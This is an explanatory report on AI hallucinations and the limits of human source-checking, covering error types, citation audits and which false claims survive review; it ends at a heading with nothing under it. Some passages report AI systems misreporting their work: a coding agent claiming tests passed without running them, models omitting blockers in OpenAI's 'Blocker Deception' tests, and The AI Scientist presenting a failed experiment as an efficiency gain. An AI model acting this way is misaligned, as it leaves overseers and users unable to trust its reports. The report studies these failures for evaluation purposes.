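# Human Review of AI Hallucinations and the Limits of Source-Checking

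## What is a hallucination, and what is the human reviewer meant to do?

Large language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in fluent prose, but some of what they write is false. A hallucination is false or unsupported content that an AI model presents as fact. The definition does not require intent to deceive, and it excludes guesses that the model labels as guesses and answers of "I don't know". The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used the word in 2015 for a small language model that had generated an incorrect citation link, and newspapers adopted it after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Critics object that the word makes ordinary software errors sound like quirks of a mind.

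The usual safeguard is a person who checks the output before relying on it. The kind of error determines what that person has to check it against.

### Five kinds of hallucination

The simplest kind of hallucination is a false statement of fact. In the autumn of 2026, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a digest of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. A voter can settle such a claim by checking a reliable source, in this case the state's election website.

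A fabricated source is a cited work, case, quotation or web address that never existed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three models in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout each gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, a thesis that does not exist.

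An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not say what the model cites it for. For example, an answer might state that a drug halves the risk of stroke and link to a real trial of the drug that measured only blood pressure. The link works and the title looks relevant, so only someone who reads the trial will notice the error. Auditors of AI citations therefore have to read the source as well as test the link.

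A summary can also depart from its document. In 2023 ChatGPT wrote, in a summary of a lawsuit, that the plaintiff had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The real complaint was a gun-rights group's free-speech suit against Washington State's attorney general and had nothing to do with embezzlement. Kalai and colleagues, following earlier surveys, call an error intrinsic when it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic when it contradicts the training data or the outside world. If the user has pasted in the document, a false summary is an intrinsic error, and the reviewer already has the text that refutes it. Anthropic similarly scores factual hallucinations and input hallucinations separately in its system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

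Finally, an assistant can give a false report of what it did. A coding agent may write that all the tests passed when it never ran them. Outside sources can't verify that claim, so the reviewer has to check the agent's logs or run the tests again. Developers now test for related behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

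### Why the errors read so well

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, where they learn to reproduce the statistical distribution of a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage tends to produce errors even if the training text contains none. Their proof compares generating statements with a task that is in some sense easier, sorting an even mixture of valid statements and random errors into the two groups. The error rates obey

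err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of generated statements that are wrong and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share that the same model would missort. |V| and |E| count the valid and the erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small, since every person has 364 wrong dates for each right one and pretraining tends to leave δ low. What remains is the sorting error, and that depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Spelling does. Birthdays do not, so a birthday that appears once in the training text gives the model nothing to generalise from. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers asked for Kalai's birthday "if you know", output three different dates in three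 attempts, all wrong.

Later training could teach a model to output "I don't know" instead, and developers do try. But most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model with a one-in-five chance of being right gains by guessing. Human ratings also shape training, and raters often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. That proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which seems to include a refusal. If "I don't know" does not count as an error, a model that always output it would never hallucinate, though it would be useless. In practice, developers choose how many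 questions a model should leave unanswered to reduce falsehoods.

A language model can spell every word correctly and still get a birthday wrong, which makes its errors harder for a reviewer to notice. A human author who gets dates wrong has often been careless elsewhere too, with misspelt names or patchy references, and readers learn to slow down when they see those signs. A model's text rarely shows them, because spelling and formatting follow patterns that the model can learn, and it formats an invented reference as neatly as a real one.

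Hedging is also an unreliable sign. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that nobody could fulfil, either because they were theoretically impossible or because they relied on plausible things that do not exist. It classed 66% of the resulting hallucinations as confident fabrications. Warnings that something was wrong were more common in the three models that hallucinated least, but still accompanied only 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models, CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B.

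### Where the reviewer stands

A human in the loop is an arrangement in which a person must review an AI output before it takes effect. The most common kind of checking, by a user reading a chatbot's answer, does not meet that definition because the user receives the answer whether or not anyone has checked it. The user also asked because they did not know the answer, so they will struggle to spot an error such as a wrong deadline unless they open another source.

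A professional who signs a document, such as a lawyer or a consultant, is better equipped to review it because they know the field, answer for the text and can refuse to release it. But professionals are still prone to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, and their signature doesn't prove they checked the text. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites hallucinations in court filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

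Editors, moderators and court staff receive a finished document from someone else. They never saw the prompt, may not know whether an AI wrote any of it, and have other documents waiting. But they had no part in the writing, so they have less reason to want it to be right. When a document passes through several people, each may be counting on the others to check it. In July 2025, the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a A$440,000 report with nonexistent academic sources and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The errors came to light in October, after both the firm and its client had missed them.

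Everything so far concerns review before use. Monitoring happens afterwards, when someone samples outputs already in circulation or collects complaints, and then corrects the system. Writers on autonomous weapons make a related distinction between a human in the loop, who must start each action, and a human on the loop, who can abort one. Review before use can stop an individual error, but it takes a reviewer's time for every output. Monitoring takes far less work per output and can reveal that one product errs more than another, but it comes too late for whoever relied on the answer. For example, an Air Canada customer had already bought a ticket when it emerged that the airline's chatbot had misstated the rules on bereavement fares. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer damages.

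### Counting catches and misses

Judging how good a review is requires two measures of the reviewer and one of the material. The hit rate is the share of false claims that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of true claims that the reviewer flags. The base rate is the share of reviewed claims that are false. The table shows an invented case of 100 claims with a base rate of 10%, a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

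| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| True claims | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The review has done some good. Before it, 10 claims in 100 were false; among those that passed, 3 in 84 are, or about 3.6%. Anyone who goes on to accept one of those three is guilty of overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false alarm rate f, the share of false claims among those that pass is

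b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

A hit rate means little on its own, since a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%. The chance that a flag is correct depends just as much on the base rate. In the table, 7 of 16 flags are correct. Suppose the same reviewer checks 1,000 claims from a better model whose base rate is 2%. Of the 20 false claims, the reviewer catches 14 and misses 6. The reviewer also flags 98 true claims, so seven of every eight flags are false alarms. Fewer errors get through, but each flag is less likely to be correct, and the people who have to follow up on the flags may come to ignore them.

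### How often current models are wrong

Hallucination rates vary so much with the task that a rate quoted without its task is close to meaningless. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models. The Index also found that the accuracy of GPT-4o from 2024 fell from 98.2% to 64.4% between evaluation conditions.

The best recent figures on everyday questions with practical consequences come from a test about the US midterm elections, which McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It put real voter questions to seven chatbots, namely Google's AI Mode, AI Overviews and Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity. In October 2026, 13.9% of the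 answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny, 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Error rates varied widely, at about one in three answers for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

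AA-Omniscience, a harder test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures what models know. Models must answer its 3,000 unpublished open-answer questions without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). At the end of September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the test, compared with 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

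Astra got 63% of the questions right, so its 51% rate cannot mean that half its answers are false. The published scores make sense if the rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it guessed wrong when it could have declined. On that reading, out of 100 questions Argon gets 50 right and 7 or 8 wrong and declines the rest, while Astra gets 63 right and about 19 wrong. For someone reviewing only the answers given, the base rate of errors is then roughly 13% with Argon and 23% with Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* calls Astra's factuality state of the art. Astra does give more right answers than Argon, but it also gives more wrong ones. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put another Google model at the top of the same test.

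Error rates also depend on whether claims or responses are counted. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, come from prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, graded by an AI that could search the web. About 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error, Aigazine reported. The more claims a response makes, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, a report with 50 claims has a 39% chance of containing at least one false claim.

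### The user as part of the safety design

Developers do not promise to remove these errors, and they tell users to verify what they read. Meta's Galactica, a model for scientific writing that went online in November 2022, carried the warning "Outputs may be unreliable!" Chat assistants have since displayed standing notices that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, advises designers of high-impact systems to assume that the AI will sometimes be confidently wrong, according to *Governing at Machine Speed*.

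A notice of this kind makes the user part of the safety design. The developer releases a product with a known error rate and leaves the final check to users, without knowing whether they will check or how often they would catch an error. The product doesn't always help them check, either. States United's *AI and Elections*, which covers two rounds of tests in late 2025 and early 2026, found that chatbots' answers to voters had become more accurate, but that the chatbots did not consistently send voters to their state's official election website, the obvious place to check the answers.

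## How do you check a source, and how often do AI citations fail?

A reader who wants to check an assistant's claim usually starts with the source it gave. Source-checking means opening the sources given for a claim, or finding independent ones, to see whether they support it. Many people take this to mean clicking the link, but a citation can fail in several ways, and a link that opens rules out only one of them. A complete check has five steps:

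1. Existence: is there such a work or page?
2. Identity: is it the work that the citation describes, with that title, those authors and that date?
3. Support: does it contain the claim?
4. Context: does the claim still mean the same thing alongside the rest of the source?
5. Reliability: is the source itself any good?

The steps are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The biggest increase comes between checking that a source exists and checking that it supports the claim, because a database lookup can be enough for only the first.

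### One citation, five steps

A citation in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI citations, shows how the steps work. The paper says that recent studies have found citation hallucination rates of 11% to 57% across commercially deployed models, and it cites *CiteAudit* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) as the source.

Checking that a paper exists is easy and takes no special knowledge. A search for the title finds *CiteAudit* within seconds. Software can do the same in bulk. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, looked up references in three scholarly databases at a median of 1.2 seconds each. Checking that the citation's details are right takes perhaps a minute more and needs only care. The checker compares the authors, title, year and identifier with the record, and for *CiteAudit* they match.

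*MuninAI* (2026) describes *CiteAudit*, the paper cited here, as a test of reference verification built from 6,475 real and 2,967 fabricated citations. Such a test set does not show how often commercial models fabricate citations. Naser's audit covered ten commercially deployed models and found fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8%, which round to the cited figures. *CiteAudit* also came out before Naser's audit, so Onweller and colleagues probably cited the wrong paper. A checker has to search a whole paper to be sure that it does not contain a number. This takes minutes for a short paper and hours for a book, and the checker must know the field well enough to recognise the claim in other words.

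If the checker now cites Naser's paper instead, the context still doesn't fit. Onweller and colleagues use the range to introduce a study of agents that search the web, but Naser asked ten models, including small, cheap ones such as GPT-5-nano, to list references from memory. Only a checker who reads the methods and knows that web search changes the error rate will notice the mismatch.

Judging reliability takes the most expertise. Naser had another AI model search the web for 75 of the references that the databases had failed to confirm, and it found that 8 were real, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high. The paper also gives rates of 74.1% for prompts that asked for recent references and 55.0% for prompts that asked for seminal ones. Unless these cover only some of the prompts, they are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of roughly 42% implied by the paper's table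 of models. The audit is still useful, but only as a rough range for models without search.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) paid graduate students $35 an hour to judge whether single sentences followed from the material an AI agent had received, and whether the citations were complete. Each sentence took about ten minutes, even with the material laid out. At that pace, checking a 100-sentence report would take about 17 hours and cost about $580.

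### Links that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often the web addresses in AI answers fail. Their first dataset contains answers from ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems to the 100 research questions that Du, Xu and colleagues published in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025). Two were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports with citations. The other eight were search-augmented models, which retrieve pages and use them to answer. The abstract gives 53,090 addresses for the ten systems, but the counts for each system add up to 23,269. The larger figure seems to include other systems in the dataset.

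The team's software requested each address and noted those that returned an error or no connection. A dead link can mean that the page has disappeared or that the model made up the address. To tell these apart, the software looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. Rao and colleagues count an address as stale if the archive has a copy, which shows that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if the archive has no copy from any date.

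By this method, between 5.4% and 18.5% of a system's addresses did not open, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were hallucinated. Rao and colleagues seem too confident in calling their rates lower bounds. The archive does not hold every page, so some of the "hallucinated" addresses probably belonged to obscure pages it had not saved, which would make the rate too high. But some websites show a generic page for any address, which can make an invented one appear to work.

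A stale page may have supported the claim when the model retrieved it, and a reviewer can check this in the archived copy, but an invented address leaves nothing to read. None of the dead links from four OpenAI search models, including GPT-4.1, appeared in the archive, which suggests the models generated some addresses instead of copying them from search results. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once led to real pages.

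Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the addresses from the two agents combined were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. The combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied 11,309 of the 15,430 addresses and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent drawing on many pages may blend their addresses into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They could not test either idea without access to the companies' systems.

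Google's agent gave 113 addresses per question and OpenAI's gave 41, but the longer source lists did not have better links. Given how often each agent invented addresses, a typical report would contain about 15 invented addresses if it came from Google's agent and one or two if it came from OpenAI's.

The second dataset has 168,021 addresses from three models that answered experts' questions in 32 fields. GPT-5.1 gave 46 addresses per question, of which 8.5% did not open. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28, with 9.4% dead, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, with 4.2% dead. Three models are too few to establish a rule. The team also took the addresses from the search results each provider returned, so the counts probably include pages the models found but did not cite. Failure rates varied by subject as well, and 4.0% of Claude's addresses failed in mathematics compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.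 Dead links are at least easy to repair, and all three models cut them to under 1% with a link-checking tool from the same team.

Models that work from memory do much worse. Naser's audit could not confirm 11.4% of GPT-5-mini's references or 56.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's in the databases. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini's rate was a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's, but Haiku 4.5's was higher than Haiku 3.5's 48.8%. Rates also vary among specialised products. Shi et al., in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, found hallucinated references at rates from 2.9% to 36.8% across six medical AI research systems. Some hallucinated references are published, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that there were at least 146,932 of these in 2025.

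### Real sources, wrong details

In some recent audits of AI-generated scholarly references, few were fabricated, but many had errors in the details that identify the source. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that mid-2025 models had produced and a human expert had not found. Of these, 22 (3%) were fabricated, 408 (64%) had wrong details, and 211 (33%) were perfect. Results varied widely by product. ChatGPT's deep research agent fabricated no references, and 78% of its references were perfect.

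Newer models have the same weakness. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study in which Shin and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on. The researchers compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Only 0.6% of the problems were pure fabrications, while 77% were valid PubMed numbers that belonged to a different article. All three companies have since released stronger models, but the models in this study are newer than any that Rao and colleagues or Onweller and colleagues tested.

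Yesil Science describes these errors as real papers cited for claims that don't appear in them, which goes further than what was measured. A wrong number points to the wrong paper, but the paper that the reference describes may well exist under another number and support the claim. A reader who only tests the link will miss the error, because the link opens a genuine medical paper, but reading the title on the page will reveal it in seconds.

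Identifiers seem to be a weak point in general. *MuninAI* reports that Rao and Callison-Burch checked AI-written references field by field across 931 papers and found that the DOI, the permanent code publishers assign to an article, was wrong most often. Like a birthday, a DOI follows almost no pattern that a model could learn.

### Pages that do not contain the claim

Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC measured how often cited pages support the sentences they are cited for. They ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. A program split each report into sentences and paired every sentence with its citation. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to the uncited sentences before it. The program then fetched each cited page, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in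 it. To calibrate the judge's verdicts on facts, the team reviewed 50 to 100 of them by hand. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
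| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links in these reports nearly always lead to a working page on the right subject, but with most of the models, the page supports the sentence about half the time. Onweller and colleagues call their last measure factual accuracy, but even a true sentence fails if the cited page does not contain the fact or the judge is unsure. The rule about uncited sentences probably lowers the scores as well. If a model opens a paragraph with a general remark and cites a source three sentences later, the program checks the remark against that source.

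More searching made support worse. When the researchers raised the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The abstract gives the average drop as 42%, which is in percentage points. At every setting, at least 92% of links opened and led to relevant pages. A report based on two tool calls probably has few citations, so the scores at that setting are rough, but GPT-5.4's score also fell between ten calls and 150, from 45.9% to 16.7%.

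Hirsch and colleagues studied where such errors enter three open-source research systems. In each system, AI agents pass information to one another: some search, some take notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of the samples, while the note-taking agent in Nvidia's AI-Q, which merges several documents, made mistakes in 71%. Together with the fall in support at greater search depth, this suggests that models make mistakes mainly when they combine sources.

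For each sentence in a final report, an AI judge first decided whether the sentence needed a citation and then whether the attached citations supported it. The share that passed, called citation recall, was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. These figures are approximate because they come from 20 questions, and the judge's method matched human verdicts exactly on 76% of 50 sentences in a related labelling task. Around 31% of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults, such as a missing reference for something the agent had read. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of errors were hallucinations, and its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it.

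Earlier work found similar gaps in medical answers. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models and found that the models' sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The same review describes a possible cause. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the inner workings of a search-augmented model and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement had come from the cited passage.

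Some cited sources are real but irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026) audited twenty outputs from each of several research systems and found only five invented references from one system, InternAgent-1.5. But about 40% of that system's real references came from unrelated fields. The auditors made a competing system, which had no invented references in their test.

### Why citation scores disagree

Research agents look much better on the citation test in *DeepResearch Bench*. Du and colleagues used an AI model to extract every statement that came with a web address, merge duplicates, and judge whether the page supported each statement. The share that passed was 90% for Perplexity's agent, 84% for Grok's, 81% for Gemini's and 78% for OpenAI's, all in their 2025 versions.

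This score leaves out any claim without a citation. Suppose a report makes ten claims that need a source and cites sources for four, but only three of those sources support the claims they are cited for. Its citation accuracy is 3/4, or 75%, while its citation recall is 3/10, or 30%. On 50 questions, 87.6% of AI-Q's citations supported the claims they were attached to, but only 64.5% of the sentences that needed support had it. Rao and colleagues add that the *DeepResearch Bench* score assumes the cited pages can be retrieved, although many of the links are dead.

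*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, grades citations mainly on whether a report cites the primary documents that a specialist would expect. It consists of 100 tasks adapted from Perplexity users' requests. Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each task, of which about five concern citations. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score weights them by importance. Citation quality scores ranged from 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search to 64.6% for Perplexity's own agent. Gemini's agent scored 51.5%, and OpenAI's, running on its o3 model, scored 45.8%.

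These results are consistent with the 81% and 78% that the two companies' agents scored on *DeepResearch Bench*. A report can cite a news article that fully supports a company's revenue figure and still miss the *DRACO* criterion, because the expert wanted the company's filing. Perplexity's first place deserves some caution, since the company built the test from its own users' requests. But the experts reworked any task on which Perplexity's agent scored above 90%, which should have put its agent at a disadvantage.

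| Measure | What it counts | A claim with no citation | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy (Du and colleagues) | Cited statements that the page supports | Ignored | 78–90% for four agents |
| Fact check (Onweller and colleagues) | Sentence and citation pairs that the page supports | Ignored, unless a later citation covers it | 24–77% for 14 models |
| Citation recall (Hirsch and colleagues) | Sentences needing a source that have adequate support | Fails | 7–59% for three agents |
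| Citation quality (*DRACO*) | Experts' criteria, mainly on citing primary documents | Fails if the experts wanted a source there | 42–65% for seven systems |

Any of these scores can mislead on its own. In *DREAM* (2026), an open-source agent called Smolagents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored under 5 for citation integrity, mostly because it rarely tied its claims to specific sources. Yet it had the highest factuality score of the three agents tested, at 58. Much of such a report may be right, but it gives a reviewer few sources to check. The reviewer has to find independent sources, which usually takes longer than reading cited ones.

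### Context and reliability

Few audits score context separately. Hirsch and colleagues come closest. They checked whether the full document still supported passages that the search agents had copied word for word from web pages. For 3.8% of AI-Q's passages and 6.4% of MS-Agent's, it did not, because the excerpt left out context that the meaning depended on. In these cases, a reviewer who searches the page for the quoted words will find them, and will see the problem only by reading the surrounding text.

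Reliability is even harder to score because experts disagree about which sources are good, but audits can show where citations point. Rao and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to cite academic or scholarly sources, yet 18.2% of the web addresses they collected from it led to the discussion site Reddit. The share was under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Reddit thread may be a fair source for what patients say about a drug's side effects, but not for how common those side effects are.

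Citation results also depend on which version of a product is tested. *Sources of Truth* (2026) put mental health questions both to consumer products and to models accessed through a developer interface. In English, ChatGPT cited 641 different websites, while GPT-5.4 mini, accessed through OpenAI's developer interface, cited 21. Across all languages, GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only about half of its answers. When it didn't search, it still gave substantive answers, but without citations. Google's and Perplexity's models were much closer to their consumer products. Anthropic's objection that part of the voting test used the developer interface is therefore a valid concern for citation audits too, at least for OpenAI's models.

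## Which false claims survive a careful source check?

A careful checker opens every link in an AI answer and checks whether it leads to the right work and whether that work makes the same claim in the same sense. This catches invented references, dead links and unsupported citations. The answer can still be wrong if it leaves out a decisive fact, combines its sources badly or relies on sources that are wrong themselves. It may also contain claims that no outside source could confirm.

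### Missing facts

Ibuprofen relieves pain, costs little and needs no prescription. An assistant could cite a good source for each of these statements and still harm a reader who takes the blood thinner warfarin, if it omits that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The omission is not strictly a hallucination, since everything in the answer is true, but it leads to one if the assistant concludes that ibuprofen is a safe choice for this reader.

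A source check starts from the sentences in the answer, so it can miss facts the answer left out. Reading the surrounding context in the cited sources helps only if one of those sources contains the missing fact.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that plans, runs and writes up experiments. The system was asked to reduce the computing resources needed to train a neural network while maintaining accuracy. The training schedule it tried raised accuracy but used more computing resources, so the experiment failed. The system's paper still presented the result as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. Checking the accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem.

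The same system presented micro-batching, a standard training technique, as a new idea because its keyword searches had missed earlier work that used other terms. No citation can establish that an idea is new, because that would require showing that no earlier work contains it. The checker has to know the field or search it independently.

One-sided answers are another kind of omission. Rasheed and colleagues cite an audit called DeepTRACE, which found that deep research agents often gave strongly one-sided and overconfident answers to debated questions. Many claims in those answers also lacked support, but an answer can be one-sided even if every argument in it has a good source. A checker can look for missing arguments by searching for the opposite conclusion, such as "ibuprofen risks" after reading an answer about ibuprofen's benefits.

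### Conclusions that no source contains

Suppose one report gives an infection rate of 2% for hospital A and another gives 4% for hospital B. An assistant that retrieves both may conclude that patients are twice as likely to catch an infection in hospital B. Both numbers are in the reports and the arithmetic is right. But if A's report covers only planned operations and B's includes emergencies, the comparison is weak evidence of which hospital is safer.

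Errors like this are probably common, since the agents that Hirsch and colleagues studied erred far more often when merging several documents than when condensing one. They are also easy to miss, and *From Fluent to Verifiable* seems to contain one. In the main text, Rasheed and colleagues cite one study for failure rates of 41% to 86.7% in systems of cooperating AI agents, depending on the system and the task. They cite other work for the point that agents often fail when they lack a lasting memory. A figure caption combines these as "41-86.7% failure rates without persistent memory" and cites only the first study. A checker who opened that study would expect to find those two numbers, and could easily approve the citation without noticing that the condition about memory came from somewhere else.

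Sometimes only a specialist can judge whether a real source supports the claim attributed to it. Rasheed and colleagues report that ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry, planned correct syntheses but attributed its reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. A lay checker would find a real paper about a similar reaction, but would need a chemist to say whether its conditions apply to the planned one.

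When an answer draws on several sources, the checker can look for one that states the combined conclusion. If none does, the checker has to judge the inference, which takes knowledge of the subject.

### Citations added after the answer

A model can produce an answer from what it learned in training and then attach whichever retrieved passage seems to fit, though readers tend to assume that a citation shows where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. In their terms, a citation is correct if it supports the statement and faithful if the model relied on it, so a post-rationalized citation can be correct but not faithful.

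Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this by altering the passages given to a model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered questions from five retrieved passages and ended each sentence with one citation. The researchers then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. The passage it had originally cited was still there, so a model that chose citations by meaning should have cited it again.

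In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the television episode instead.

On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the doctored passage for 145 of 1,123 claims, or 13% (the abstract says "roughly one citation in seven"). On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved for only 3%. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had built from the same model by rewarding it for correct final answers, and those agents' citations moved about as often. The test could detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it can't rule out a smaller one.

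These rates do not measure how many citations models add after the fact, because a citation that does not move may also have been added that way if the model already knew the answer and then picked the right passage to go with it. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the original test, reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they used a much larger model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan found that those words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them, so the two studies' figures are not comparable. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model from 2024, and current commercial assistants may behave differently.

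A false claim can pass a careful source check if the model writes its answer first and then finds a single page that agrees with it. For a popular misconception, there are usually many such pages. The cited page supports the claim, and the citation leaves out any pages that contradict it. A citation added this way does little harm when the claim is true and the reader only wants to know whether it is true. But it can mislead a doctor who wants to know whether a recommendation came from the cited clinical guideline or from something else in the training data.

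### Sources that are themselves wrong

AI-written pages can contain hallucinations too. In June 2026, the digital rights group EFF reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in the previous two months. If an assistant repeated one of those quotations and linked to the article, a checker would find the same words on the page, attributed to the same person. The checker could catch the error by looking for that person on EFF's staff list.

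Invented quotations attributed to real people are harder to catch. In an earlier article, EFF described a WebProNews report that quoted EFF staff member Eva Galperin, who had never spoken to the site or given anyone the quotation. The report later disappeared, but the Wayback Machine kept a copy, so a checker who looked up the dead link there would still find the false quotation.

Choosing reputable outlets reduces this risk but does not remove it. In February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up, according to its *Editor's Note* (2026). The site had a written policy on AI tools and had for years covered the risks of relying on them. Slashdot reported that the man quoted, Scott Shambaugh, noticed he had never said the words. Until then, a reader would have had little reason to doubt the quotations.

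Invented references can also acquire catalogue entries. Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and marks them as citations, so a search for the title of a nonexistent article may produce a result if enough published papers cite it. This happened before chatbots. The publisher Elsevier used a made-up article called "The art of writing a scientific article" as a sample reference in its instructions to authors. In 2017, the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing reported that hundreds of papers had cited it, apparently because their authors had left the sample in their manuscripts.

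Yin's estimate of hallucinated references for 2025 suggests that AI adds far more material of this kind. Rasheed and colleagues also warn that whole papers fabricated by AI are contaminating Google Scholar, where later authors may find and cite them. A catalogue entry is therefore weak evidence that a work exists. The checker needs to see the work itself, or at least its page on the publisher's website.

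### Why agreement is not confirmation

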